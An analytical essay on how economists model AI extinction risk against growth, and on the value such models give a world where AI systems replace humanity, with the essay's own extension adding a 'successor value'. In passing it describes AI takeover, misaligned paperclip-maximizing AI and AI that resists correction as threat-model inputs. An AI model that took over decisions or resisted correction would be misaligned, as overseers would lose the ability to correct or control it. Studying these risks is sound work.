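# How economic models of AI catastrophe value a world in which AI systems replace humanity

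## How economic models weigh AI growth against human extinction

Some economists model advanced AI as a gamble that could make people far richer, by automating research and so speeding up growth, but could also kill everyone. They use these models to calculate how large a risk of extinction the extra wealth would justify. This requires a value for every outcome, including the world after human extinction, which they usually value at zero.

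The models assign zero value to a world without humans, even one where AI systems have built a civilization. That seems natural for an asteroid strike but less obvious for AI, because whatever killed or displaced humanity might go on existing. It might run factories, do science, and perhaps have experiences of its own. In *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected to such a model by asking, "Do digital humans count?"

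The model comes from Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), examines under what conditions society should continue developing AI or stop. The journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*. The math is simple enough to follow by hand, so it is easy to see which assumptions the result depends on.

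### Four outcomes that "catastrophe" can mean

In an *empty world*, humans are gone and nothing that could matter morally replaces them. In a *successor world*, humans are gone but AI systems carry on a civilization of their own. Someone who cares only about humans will see no difference between the two, but the difference may be very large to someone who thinks an AI system could have a life worth living.

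Humans might also survive an *AI takeover*, in which AI systems gain lasting control of the decisions that matter. People could then live in comfort or in misery. Finally, humans might choose to hand over control, and perhaps eventually the whole future, to AI systems they regard as worthy successors. A chosen handover and a violent one can both end with AI systems running everything and no humans left, but they differ in how that happened and whether anyone died or was wronged along the way.

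Jones's introduction touches on more than one of these outcomes when it warns that humans could be "left behind or even annihilated", since people who are left behind are still alive. His equations, however, contain only one bad event, in which every human dies. His later slides, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), separate two sources of danger: bad actors who use AI to design something like a lethal virus, and an "alien intelligence" more powerful than its makers. A single probability of extinction covers both, although the virus would likely leave an empty world, while the alien intelligence would presumably still exist after killing everyone.

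### Flow utility and the value of a year of life

Jones compares wealth with survival by measuring both in *flow utility*, the welfare a person gets from one year of life at a given level of consumption (roughly, what the person spends on goods and services that year). Flow utility rises with consumption, but with diminishing returns. The first thousand dollars buys food, and the hundredth thousand buys something the person would hardly miss. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) told an audience at the International Monetary Fund, "We do not need a 4th flat screen TV or a 3rd iphone."

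A parameter written γ (gamma) sets how quickly the returns diminish. With c for consumption and ū for a constant, flow utility is

u(c) = ū + log c, if γ = 1

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), if γ is above 1.

When γ = 1 (economists call this "log utility"), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and welfare can grow without limit. When γ is above 1, welfare cannot rise above a ceiling, ū, however wealthy a person becomes. Each doubling of consumption closes half of the remaining distance to the ceiling when γ = 2, and three quarters when γ = 3. γ also measures risk aversion, because people who gain little welfare from extra wealth have little reason to gamble for it.

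The constant ū also sets how much better it is to be alive than dead. Jones gives death a utility of zero, so a year of life must have positive utility if people are to prefer it. He estimates that utility from what people and governments pay for safety. US policymakers value an existing life at around $10 million, as Jones notes in the draft paper that goes with the 2025 slides. This figure applies to small risks and implies that avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to a person. A 40-year-old has perhaps 40 years left, which makes each year worth about $250,000. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. Jones writes this ratio as v(c), so v = 6 for the average American today.

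If today's consumption is set to 1, flow utility today is 6 for any γ. Its ceiling is 7 when γ = 2 and 6.5 when γ = 3. Infinite wealth would therefore raise an average American's yearly utility by a sixth when γ = 2 and by a twelfth when γ = 3, while death would reduce it to zero.

The last input to these models is the discount rate, the fixed percentage by which economists usually reduce the value of welfare for each year of delay. A steady flow of welfare that lasts forever then has a finite value, equal to 50 years' worth at a rate of 2% and 100 years' worth at 1%. In *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, a guide to Jones's paper for effective altruists, Houlden (2024) points out that the rate can also represent the yearly chance that something other than AI ends the world. Houlden cites official rates of 2% in the United States and 3.5% in Britain, and adds that longtermists,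 who give great weight to the far future, generally choose lower ones.

### Choosing how long to run the AI

In Jones's simple model, each year that society runs an AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. A hypothetical "social planner" chooses how many years to run it to maximize expected total welfare. To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that, if humanity survives, it stays at the new level of consumption forever.

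The planner weighs one more year of running as follows. The gain is 10% of consumption. The loss is a 1% chance of forfeiting life, and since a year of life is worth six times consumption, that chance costs 6% of consumption. Ten is more than six, so the AI runs. But as people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them relative to their consumption, and the cost of each further year of running rises. The planner stops when

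v(c) = g/δ,

where g is the growth that a year of AI brings and δ (delta) the yearly risk. Here g/δ is 10, so the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten times consumption. The size of the population and the discount rate have dropped out, because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

How soon v rises from 6 to 10 depends on γ. With γ = 1, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow about 55-fold. At 10% a year, that takes 40 years of running the AI, and the chance of extinction over those years adds up to 33%. The gain would be enormous, since income per person in the United States has risen only about 18-fold since 1870, but a one-in-three chance of killing everyone is a startling risk to take for it. With γ = 2, v reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57%, so the planner runs the AI for 4.5 years and accepts a 4% chance of extinction. With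 γ = 3, the planner runs it for 2.4 years and accepts a 2% chance.

The yearly risk matters just as much. If it is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss from running the AI for a year is equivalent to 12% of consumption, while the gain is 10%. The planner therefore never turns the AI on, even with γ = 1, instead of running it for 40 years. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up".

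By this reasoning, poorer people should accept a higher risk of extinction, because extra consumption matters more to them. With γ = 2, someone who lives on half the average American consumption has a v of 2.5. That person would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% in exchange for 10% growth, compared with about 1.7% for the average American.

The simple model is biased toward running the AI because it assumes the economy stagnates whenever the AI is off. Houlden instead let the economy grow at 2% a year during those periods and spread the risk out over time. With these changes and γ just above 1, the optimal time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15.

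### Accepting or refusing a one-time risk

Jones's richer model builds in that ordinary growth from the start. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows at 10%, and mortality may fall too. The price is a single risk at the moment of adoption: with probability δ, every human dies, and the model counts the world after that as zero. The choice is now yes or no. Write U₀ for the total discounted welfare of the future without AI and U₁ for the total with AI if all goes well. The planner should adopt the AI if (1 − δ)U₁ is greater than U₀, which means that the highest acceptable risk is

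δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁.

The *risk cutoff* is the highest one-time probability of catastrophe at which using the AI is still the better choice in the model. It is practical because economists can calculate it without estimating the actual risk. The LessWrong thread connects it with what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a "Faust parameter".

Jones uses an effective discount rate of 2%, made up of 1% for time preference net of births and 1% for deaths. When γ = 2, a person at the ceiling of 7 forever would get 7 ÷ 0.02 = 350 units of welfare. Without AI, people take time to get rich at 2% growth, so U₀ is 25 units lower, at 325. With 10% growth they get rich sooner, so U₁ is only about 8 units below 350, at about 342. U₀/U₁ is therefore roughly 0.95, and the cutoff is 4.9%.

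So the ordinary human future, with no advanced AI in it, already holds 325 of the 350 units that unlimited wealth could provide. Even a "singularity", in which consumption becomes infinite on the first day, adds only the last 25, and the cutoff rises no further than 7.1%. Jones's results for all the cases are these:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
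|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the top row, γ is just above 1, and utility has almost no ceiling in practice. When γ is exactly 1, the singularity cutoff is 100%, so any chance of infinite consumption, however small, would justify the gamble. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that a large economics literature concentrates on values above 1.

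Longer life raises the acceptable extinction risk much more than greater wealth does. If AI also halves mortality, from 1% a year to 0.5%, life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200, and the cutoff for γ = 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%. The ceiling on utility limits the value of extra consumption within a year, but not the value of extra years. Markus' Academy, the Princeton lecture series where Jones presented the work in May 2023, summarized the change in its notes as trading "lives vs lives" instead of "lives vs consumption". Lower mortality cuts the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the same yearly welfare worth a third more in total, so a planner would accept up to a 25% chance of extinction for that gain alone. Houlden derives the same 25% and uses it to explain why the cutoffs in the lower-mortality columns cluster just above that figure.

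Some of this gain goes to people who do not exist yet. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow permanently faster, and the planner counts every additional person in full. He acknowledges this and gives another example, in which a fixed number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling the length of life then doubles the number of people alive at any time, and the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 50%. The result therefore does not depend on permanent population growth, but the planner still adds up years of life regardless of who lives them.

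A lower discount rate reduces the cutoff if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but raises it if AI halves mortality. Jones tries an effective rate of 0.55% in the singularity case. Without longer lives, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1% for γ = 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% for γ = 3, because extinction loses more when the future is discounted less. As the rate approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk. With mortality halved, the cutoff rises to about 91% for both values of γ. The effective rate with AI is then only 0.05%, so the planner counts the equivalent of 2,000 years of welfare if the AI works and about 180 if society never uses it. Cutting mortality by half a percentage point therefore moves the cutoff for γ = 3 from about 1% to 91%, and this sensitivity makes the result better evidence about the formula than about AI.

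### How firm the figures are

The figures above come from the 2023 working paper, and Jones's later figures differ slightly. His August 2025 slides, which recap the journal article, put the cutoff at "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3, compared with 4.9% and 1.9% respectively in the working paper. For γ = 3 with mortality halved, the slides give 25% instead of 26.5%. The one-in-three gamble under log utility is unchanged. Houlden, writing in April 2024, describes a version of the richer model in which society discounts the welfare of future generations at one rate and individuals discount their own later years at another. The working paper has no such split, which may explain why its cutoff for γ = 2 is higher. The ordering of the results is the same in every version, but the 4.9% is best treated as approximate.

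Jones acknowledges that the assumption of 10% growth is generous. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth accelerates only after AI has automated the vast majority of an economy's "weak links", the tasks that slow down all the others, so the dangers may arrive before the large gains. If AI raised growth to 4% instead of 10%, the formula above with γ = 2 would give a cutoff of 2.5%, about half the original.

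In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones cautions that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions. Some LessWrong readers were more skeptical. One complained that Jones's paper only formalizes a point that words could make just as well, since so many of the coefficients are unknown or matters of opinion. That seems too harsh, because few people would have guessed without the algebra that infinite wealth raises tolerance for risk so little, or that longer lives raise it so much.

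Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same 10% chance of dying either way. At the end of the working paper, Jones concedes that many people feel the two are different, and that feeling could justify lower cutoffs. Human history continues if one person in ten dies, but if everyone dies, what happens next depends on which of the four outcomes has occurred, and valuing that outcome differently would change the cutoff.

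## Where the zero enters the models and what it covers

Economists make two choices when they assign a value of zero to the world after a catastrophe, and they usually discuss only one of them. They choose a number for the utility of being dead and decide whose welfare to count. The number for death can be arbitrary, as long as they measure all other utilities relative to it. Counting only human welfare is a value judgment, because it makes a world where AI systems have replaced humanity exactly as good as an empty one.

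### Setting death to zero

Jones calls the zero for death "a free normalization" and says "we could have chosen any other value". The choice doesn't change the differences in value between outcomes, just as a hill's height above a house is the same whether a surveyor measures from sea level or from the valley floor.

The rule for accepting a one-time risk shows why. Write D for the value of the world after the catastrophe. The planner adopts the AI if (1 − δ)U₁ + δD is greater than U₀, so the highest acceptable risk is

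δ* = (U₁ − U₀)/(U₁ − D).

This formula contains only differences between the values of outcomes. In Jones's richer model with γ = 2, U₀ is 325, U₁ is 341.7 and D is 0, so the cutoff is 16.7 ÷ 341.7, or 4.9%. Adding 1,000 to all three values changes neither difference, so the cutoff stays the same.

The cutoff depends on the gap between the value of life and the value of death. If every year of life were worth ten units more while death stayed at zero, U₀ and U₁ would each rise by 500 and the cutoff would fall to 2%. Jones therefore uses evidence to set this gap, through the constant ū. A constant like this is needed when γ is above 1, because the rest of the utility formula, c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), is then negative at every level of consumption. Without ū, death would be better than life no matter how much a person consumed.

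*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) accepts that odd ranking on purpose. It examines whether households would veto AI development if they could not buy shares in the private companies that profit from it. The paper sets the value of extinction at zero and adds no constant, so with γ above 1 extinction scores higher than any human life. It calls this choice conservative because if households veto AI even when the model scores extinction above survival, fear of extinction cannot be driving the veto. It adds that a harsher penalty for extinction would strengthen the veto.

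### Counting only humans

The restriction to humans is easier to overlook because it is built into the population term. Jones multiplies flow utility by N, the number of people, and by the probability that they survive. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), which examines how extinction risk changes the rate at which people discount the future, N grows or shrinks steadily until the date of extinction and equals zero afterward. With no people left to count, the value after that date is zero, even without an explicit assumption that a world without humans is worthless.

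AI systems can even make decisions inside a model without being counted in its welfare sum. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), investors choose how much AI capacity to install, and the choices of AI agents determine how much useful service that capacity provides. A social planner can improve on the investors' choice because the planner accounts for wages and shared risks that individual investors ignore. The planner tries to raise human welfare, which the paper writes as the utility of a household.

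Economists have long studied nonhuman agents in this way, and they can predict how termites cooperate without adding termites to social welfare. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) cites economic work on cooperation among ants and termites and on how birds divide their labor, and applies the same approach to superintelligent AI. The paper also points out that earlier work, including Jones's, assumes a misaligned superintelligence will harm humans. Dropping that assumption could change the probability of a catastrophe but not its value.

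A sum that counts only humans is a natural choice for a study of wages or investment. But when a decision could lead to humanity's replacement, that sum gives a successor world the same value as an empty one, and adding a constant to every outcome doesn't change this. Suppose that a successor world were worth 100 of Jones's units and an empty world nothing. With γ = 2, the planner would accept a 6.9% risk of the successor world but only a 4.9% risk of the empty one. Adding 1,000 to every outcome would leave both figures unchanged, whereas excluding the 100 units would lower the first to 4.9%.

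Evidence on the value of life doesn't help determine whether a civilization of AI systems is better or worse than a dead planet, or by how much. Jones's figure of $250,000 for a year of life measures only how much better living is than dying for a human being.

### How Growiec and Prettner score doom

Growiec and Prettner (2026) are unusually open about the choice. In the introduction to *The Economics of p(doom)*, they say they will judge possible futures from a "human-centric social welfare perspective". P(doom) is an informal term for the probability that AI wipes out or permanently disempowers humanity.

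They sort those futures with four questions and give each a probability. Does transformative AI arrive, meaning AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task (p₁)? Does it take over the most important decisions (p₂)? Is it misaligned, so that its goals conflict with the long-run flourishing of humankind (p₃)? If its goals are good at first, does it resist correction when circumstances change or people learn that the goals were flawed (p₄)? The probability of doom is then

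p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If each answer has a 50% chance of being yes, doom has a probability of 19%. In this scheme, doom can happen only after a takeover. The best future, which Growiec and Prettner call "cornucopia", also requires a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back and prevent a growth explosion. The takeover need not be violent. They note that people may give up their power voluntarily, for efficiency or under pressure from competitors.

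Growiec and Prettner describe five ways things could go wrong. The AI may not care about humans at all. Its goals may leave out something people need, such as oxygen or fresh water, or include something that kills them, such as a useful but deadly bacterium. The side effects of rapid growth may build up until they threaten human survival. Or the AI may stop working, leaving people dependent on machines they cannot run.

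In the case where the AI does not care about humans, it maximizes

∫ e^(−ρt) u(C†) dt,

which is the discounted sum, at rate ρ, of the utility it gets from a good called C†. This is some good that humans don't value and that does not keep them alive, and the stock example is paperclips. In the cornucopia case the AI maximizes the same expression, under the same limit on resources, with human consumption C in place of C†. The planner scores cornucopia at W_A, a large positive number, and the paperclip world at zero. With a probability p₃ of misalignment, expected welfare is

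p₃ · 0 + (1 − p₃)W_A.

The paperclip integral describes what the AI pursues, not how happy it is. A thermostat also has a target temperature but doesn't enjoy reaching it. Growiec and Prettner stress that the scenario does not require the AI to be conscious, but it does not rule out consciousness either. Their zero therefore covers a lifeless paperclip factory, a civilization of AI systems with excellent lives, and one whose members suffer. Under the definition of alignment, even an AI civilization that humans had deliberately chosen as their successor would count as misaligned if its goals did not serve human flourishing.

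Their discussion of social welfare functions covers in detail how to weigh humans against one another. A "Benthamite" planner adds up everybody's welfare, a "Millian" one averages it, and a "Rawlsian" one cares only about the worst-off person. A general formula contains all three as special cases, with one parameter for the importance of population size and another for aversion to inequality, but none for whether anyone besides humans counts.

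The zero for disempowerment is harder to justify, even on a human-centric view, because a sum of human welfare ought to include people who live under AI rule. Growiec and Prettner define doom as extinction or permanent disempowerment, but in their calculations they assume that a misaligned AI causes extinction at once. They therefore leave out survivors who live comfortably without power. They also leave out survivors whose lives are worse than death, because their model keeps consumption above subsistence and utility above zero. Yet the paper mentions the physical and mental suffering that people might endure in a dystopia run by AI.

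In Growiec and Prettner's preferred case, risk aversion is 1.5 (their θ is Jones's γ), the discount rate is 3%, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. The planner then accepts a one-time extinction risk of at most 0.28%. If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner adopts the AI only if humanity has at least 196 years left after the takeover. If the risk keeps rising with consumption, the planner never adopts the AI. Growiec and Prettner contrast these limits with the 10–25% estimates of p(doom) that industry leaders such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic have given.

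Under log utility, the acceptable one-time risk rises to 45%. Even so, if the AI were coming anyway, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on making AI safe.

The 0.28% looks less solid because Growiec and Prettner do not base the difference in utility between life and death on data about the value of life. They measure consumption as a multiple of a subsistence minimum, at which living is worth as much as being dead. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum, apparently because they use a yearly income in dollars and a minimum of one dollar. At that level, with θ = 1.5, people already enjoy 99.5% of the greatest utility that any amount of wealth could bring. A year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption,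 compared with Jones's figure of six. Using Jones's figure in their model would raise the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. Both papers set the utility of death at zero, so that choice does not explain the difference.

### Catastrophe by definition

Some economists settle the status of a successor world in their definitions, before they start modeling. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) studies whether faster technological progress makes an existential catastrophe more likely. It defines such a catastrophe as human extinction or "a similarly complete and permanent loss of welfare", and it uses "humanity" and "human civilization" interchangeably. Slides for the paper (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) describe a catastrophe that "kills everyone or, similarly, permanently sets global welfare to ∼0".

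Human welfare is zero in any world without humans, but global welfare is zero only if whoever remains has no welfare either. The definition joins the two ideas with the word "similarly", which leaves no way to describe a flourishing successor world and so excludes the question of what such a world would be worth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) use "existential risk" without defining it in the abstract of the December 2025 version. They focus there on the growth rate of technology that minimizes risk, which they find is typically positive and may be high.

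Part of their argument concerns only the probability of catastrophe, so it holds whatever value one places on AI successors. In their simplest model, each level of technology carries some yearly chance of catastrophe. If the dangerous levels come before the safe ones, a society that moves through the dangerous levels faster spends less time at them and so faces less total risk.

Values matter in the paper's model once it includes a planner who can sacrifice consumption for safety. As society gets richer, the planner has more to lose and less need for extra consumption, so spending on safety rises. Risk can then rise at first and later fall, a pattern the paper calls an "existential risk Kuznets curve". The planner stands to lose the entire discounted future, because the formula assigns zero value to everything after a catastrophe. If a successor world had positive value, the planner would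 have less to lose and spend less on safety. If it were worse than an empty world, the planner would spend more.

The philosophers who shaped the study of existential risk defined it more loosely. According to *Existential risk*, an AI Alignment Forum entry by Bloom, Pace and colleagues, Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002 for outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His later paper *Existential Risk* specifies that this potential is for "desirable future development". Neither definition mentions humans. AI systems built on Earth originate there, so if they count as intelligent life, human extinction followed by a good AI civilization might not be an existential catastrophe. A planet covered in paperclip factories still would be, because nothing desirable would ever develop on it.

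The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Whether replacement by AI fits this definition depends on whether humanity's potential includes what its creations go on to achieve. Growiec and Prettner quote the definition in a footnote when they introduce existential risk. The definition leaves the value of a successor world open, but their welfare function sets it at zero.

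In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves considers human extinction a useful concept but finds it too narrow, because analysts worry just as much about outcomes that would be similarly bad without killing everyone. Other definitions therefore refer to a loss of actual or expected value. Extinction may also be too broad a criterion, since it includes every world in which successors replace humanity, however good that world is.

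In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to defining catastrophe by value. The dominant approach in the field, they say, measures catastrophe by the loss of vast amounts of value, as utilitarians, transhumanists and longtermists understand value. They argue that most people do not share these assumptions and that it is undemocratic for a field that speaks for humanity to build them in. This is a fair point in favor of defining catastrophe simply as extinction, because people can agree that everyone has died without agreeing on what the future was worth, but it is less help to an economist who has to put a number on extinction.

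The zero would be controversial even if nothing came after humanity. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes three positions. Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of dying out is bad. Further-loss views also count the loss of everything that would have followed, and pro-extinctionist views hold that a world without humans would be better. Jones and the other modelers take a further-loss view, because their sums include the welfare of people not yet born.

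The main models and definitions classify the possible outcomes as follows:

| | Empty world | Successor world | Humans survive without control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Zero | Zero | Not in the model |
| Growiec and Prettner | Zero | Zero | Doom, scored as if extinct |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe only if the loss of welfare is as complete as in extinction |
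| Bostrom, *Existential Risk* | Catastrophe | Depends on how desirable the successor is | Catastrophe if it destroys most of the potential |
| Ord | Catastrophe | Depends on what humanity's potential includes | Catastrophe if it destroys the potential |

### Whether the zero is only a simplification

Economists can reply that all models simplify, and that writing N for the number of people isn't a judgment on the moral status of machines. Jones says he wants to "elucidate the economic forces" rather than provide an exact answer. Growiec and Prettner state their human-centric standard on the first page, so a reader can take 0.28% as the most the planner should accept if only human welfare counts. Doing better with the usual tools would also be hard, since nobody has data on the welfare of an AI civilization.

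This reply successfully defends the economists, who need not believe that a successor world would be worthless, but it is a weaker defense of their numbers. A simplification is safe if relaxing it leaves the answer roughly the same, or changes it in a way the modeler can track. Jones can leave out population growth, for example, because it only changes the discount rate. Growiec and Prettner calculate the acceptable one-time risk for 80 combinations of growth, discounting and risk aversion, and they describe their main conclusion as robust, but they value the world after the catastrophe at zero in all 80. Anyone who uses their figures to set policy adopts that zero too, whether or not the economists meant to endorse it.

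A modeler can avoid taking a position by reporting the risk of catastrophe without putting a value on the outcome. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) does this, defining catastrophe as the irreversible loss of human control over AI. In its scenario, a leading AI company that develops at full speed runs a 75% risk of catastrophe. The company could instead devote all its computing power to safety research first, then follow its original development path about a year late, the longest delay the scenario allows. The risk would then drop to 8%, even if safety research were only just productive enough for the plan to work. Under this plan, customers would lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years.

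Gan reports the two figures separately and "does not convert one into the other", so readers can use the results whether they look forward to AI successors or dread them. But this also means the model cannot determine whether an 8% risk is worth taking. Gan takes the limit on risk, roughly 1% a month, from a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Whoever sets such a limit still has to decide how bad the catastrophe would be.

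## How much risk is acceptable if a successor world has a value of its own

Jones's formula assigns a value of zero to the world after a catastrophe. Readers can replace that zero with their own judgment of how good or bad that world would be and see how much the acceptable risk changes. The rule below is this report's extension of Jones's richer model. Jones has not published it, and its results are not his recommendations.

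### Replacing the zero

The judgment is a single number, the *successor value* s, which is the value of the successor world divided by the value of the human future without advanced AI. An empty world still has a value of zero. Someone who believes s is 0.5 thinks a successor world is exactly as good as a coin toss between the ordinary human future and an empty world, while believing s is −1 means thinking that a coin toss between the human future and the successor world is only as good as an empty world.

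As before, U₀ is the value of the human future without the AI and U₁ its value if the AI succeeds. The world after the catastrophe, which the earlier rule valued at D, is now worth sU₀, so using the AI is better if

U₀ < (1 − δ)U₁ + δsU₀.

Collecting the terms in δ turns this into δ(U₁ − sU₀) < U₁ − U₀, so the highest acceptable risk is

δ*(s) = (U₁ − U₀)/(U₁ − sU₀).

The last step is to divide the top and bottom by U₁. The published cutoff, δ₀, equals 1 − U₀/U₁, so U₀/U₁ is 1 − δ₀, and

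δ*(s) = δ₀ / (1 − s(1 − δ₀)).

This form needs only the published cutoff from a paper, so a reader who disagrees with the assumption that the successor world has zero value can correct the paper's answer without rerunning the model. For example, the successor world worth 100 of Jones's units in the last section has an s of 100/325, or 0.31, and the formula gives the same 6.9%.

At s = 1 the cutoff reaches 100%. At that value or above, the planner would use the AI even if catastrophe were certain, because the successor world would be at least as good as the human future it replaced. A planner with s just above 1 would still prefer that the AI succeed and humans survive, but would prefer the catastrophe once s exceeded U₁/U₀, which is only 1.05 when δ₀ is 4.9%.

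### How far the cutoff moves

The table applies the formula to four of Jones's published cutoffs for 10% growth and to the preferred case of Growiec and Prettner. (The text of their paper gives that cutoff as 0.0028% at one point, but the table behind it has 0.0028 as a fraction, or 0.28%.)

| s | Growiec and Prettner | Jones, γ = 3 | Jones, γ = 2 | Jones, γ = 2, mortality halved | Jones, γ = 1.01 |
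|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 3.6% | 4.7% |
| −1 | 0.14% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 17% | 21% |
| 0 (published) | 0.28% | 1.9% | 4.9% | 29% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0.56% | 3.7% | 9.3% | 45% | 52% |
| 0.9 | 2.7% | 16% | 34% | 80% | 84% |
| 0.99 | 22% | 66% | 84% | 98% | 98% |
| 1 or more | no cutoff | no cutoff | no cutoff | no cutoff | no cutoff |

When δ₀ is small, a successor value of s multiplies the cutoff by roughly 1/(1 − s). A catastrophe that leaves a successor destroys only a fraction 1 − s of the value of the human future, so if it destroys half as much, the planner can accept about twice the probability of catastrophe. The multiplier is exact when the cutoff is expressed as odds. For example, a cutoff of 4.9% is odds of about 1 to 19.4, and s = 0.5 doubles the odds to 1 to 9.7, or 9.3%.

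Moderate disagreements about a successor's value therefore matter less than the choice of γ, the assumed level of risk aversion. Moving s from 0 to 0.5 doubles the γ = 2 cutoff, and moving it to −1 halves it. Going from γ = 2 to near-log utility multiplies the cutoff by seven. A successor would have to be worth 90% of the human future to raise the cutoff as much.

This reverses when s is close to 1. Between s = 0.9 and s = 0.99, the γ = 2 cutoff rises from 34% to 84%, and the differences between the columns shrink as all the cutoffs approach 100%. If a successor would be nearly as valuable as humans, how much people gain from extra wealth hardly affects the cutoff, because little would be lost if it replaced humanity.

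The cutoff also shrinks as s falls far below 0, but more slowly. At s = −10, it is about a tenth of its published value. It stays above zero for any finite s because the gain from a successful AI is fixed, so a small enough risk is always worth taking.

A reader can also run the formula backward and ask what successor value would justify a given risk:

s = (δ − δ₀)/(δ(1 − δ₀)).

Jones's planner with γ = 2 would accept a 10% risk only if it believed s was at least 0.54. The threshold is 0.83 with γ = 3 and 0.97 in Growiec and Prettner's preferred case. For a 25% risk, the three thresholds rise to 0.85, 0.94 and 0.99. So under the cautious assumptions about utility, someone who thinks the risk is that high and still wants to go ahead must believe that almost nothing of value would be lost, or expect benefits the models leave out, such as longer lives. With near-log utility, however, the planner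 accepts a 10% risk unless the successor world is nearly four times as bad as the human future is good.

### When society can stop the AI

In Jones's simple model, society chooses how many years to run an AI that brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction each year. The same extension works in this model, with the successor world's value measured per year. Let u_s be the successor world's flow utility, which is the total welfare of everyone in it during one year divided by today's human population. This puts u_s on the same scale as the 6 units that an average American gets now. Because the model has no growth without AI, s is u_s/6.

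A catastrophe now swaps human lives worth u(c) a year for a successor world worth u_s a year instead of for nothing, so the planner stops when

(u(c) − u_s)/(u′(c)c) = g/δ,

where u′(c) is the extra welfare from a little more consumption. With u_s = 0 this is Jones's own stopping rule. When γ = 1, u(c) is 6 + log c and u′(c)c is 1, so consumption c* at the stopping point satisfies

log c* = 4 + u_s.

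When γ = 2, u(c) is 7 − 1/c and u′(c)c is 1/c, which gives

c* = 11/(7 − u_s).

Dividing log c* by the growth rate of 0.1 gives the number of years, and the yearly risks add up to the total.

| u_s | γ = 1: years of running the AI | Total risk | γ = 2: years of running the AI | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 20 | 18% | 2 | 2% |
| 0 (Jones) | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4% |
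| 3 | 70 | 50% | 10 | 10% |
| 6 | 100 | 63% | 24 | 21% |
| 7 | 110 | 67% | never stops | approaches 100% |

If the successor world's value, u_s, is 3, half of today's human welfare, the accepted risk rises from 33% to 50% under log utility and from 4% to 10% with γ = 2.

In this model, unlike in the one-time gamble, the planner refuses the AI altogether if u_s is below −4, whatever the value of γ. On the first day, a year of AI offers a gain of 0.1 units of yearly welfare, and the expected loss is 1% of the gap between u_s and 6, the yearly welfare of present human life. The loss cancels the gain when the gap reaches 10, at u_s = −4. The planner therefore keeps the AI switched off if the successor world is more than about two-thirds as bad as present human life is good.

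The threshold depends on the made-up risk figure. At a 2% yearly risk, Jones's planner never starts. With the extension, the planner starts if u_s is above 1. At u_s = 3, the planner runs the AI for 20 years under log utility, a total risk of 33%, or for 4 years with γ = 2, a total risk of 8%.

The two models also differ when the successor is as good as present human life (u_s = 6, or s = 1). Such a successor removes the cutoff on a one-time risk, but here the planner still stops eventually, because people who have survived decades of AI growth are richer than people today and their lives are worth more than the successor. The planner can stop and keep the gains, which is impossible when the only choice is to adopt the AI forever or never. With γ = 2, the planner runs the AI without limit only if u_s reaches 7, the most utility that any amount of wealth could give a human being.

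### Successors in other extensions of the models

The general form of Jones's problem already has a place for such a number. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a set of slides that carry the date 2023 but respond to Jones's work of 2025, writes the planner's aim as

π·u_EC + (1 − π)·u_N,

where π is the probability of an existential catastrophe, u_EC the utility if it happens and u_N the utility if it does not. Jones's 2024 article is the case in which u_EC is zero. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asks whether some existential catastrophes might not end in death, and suggests mass unemployment, concentrated power and the loss of the fulfillment people find in work. Any of these would need a u_EC other than zero. The slides propose no value for them and do not mention AI successors.

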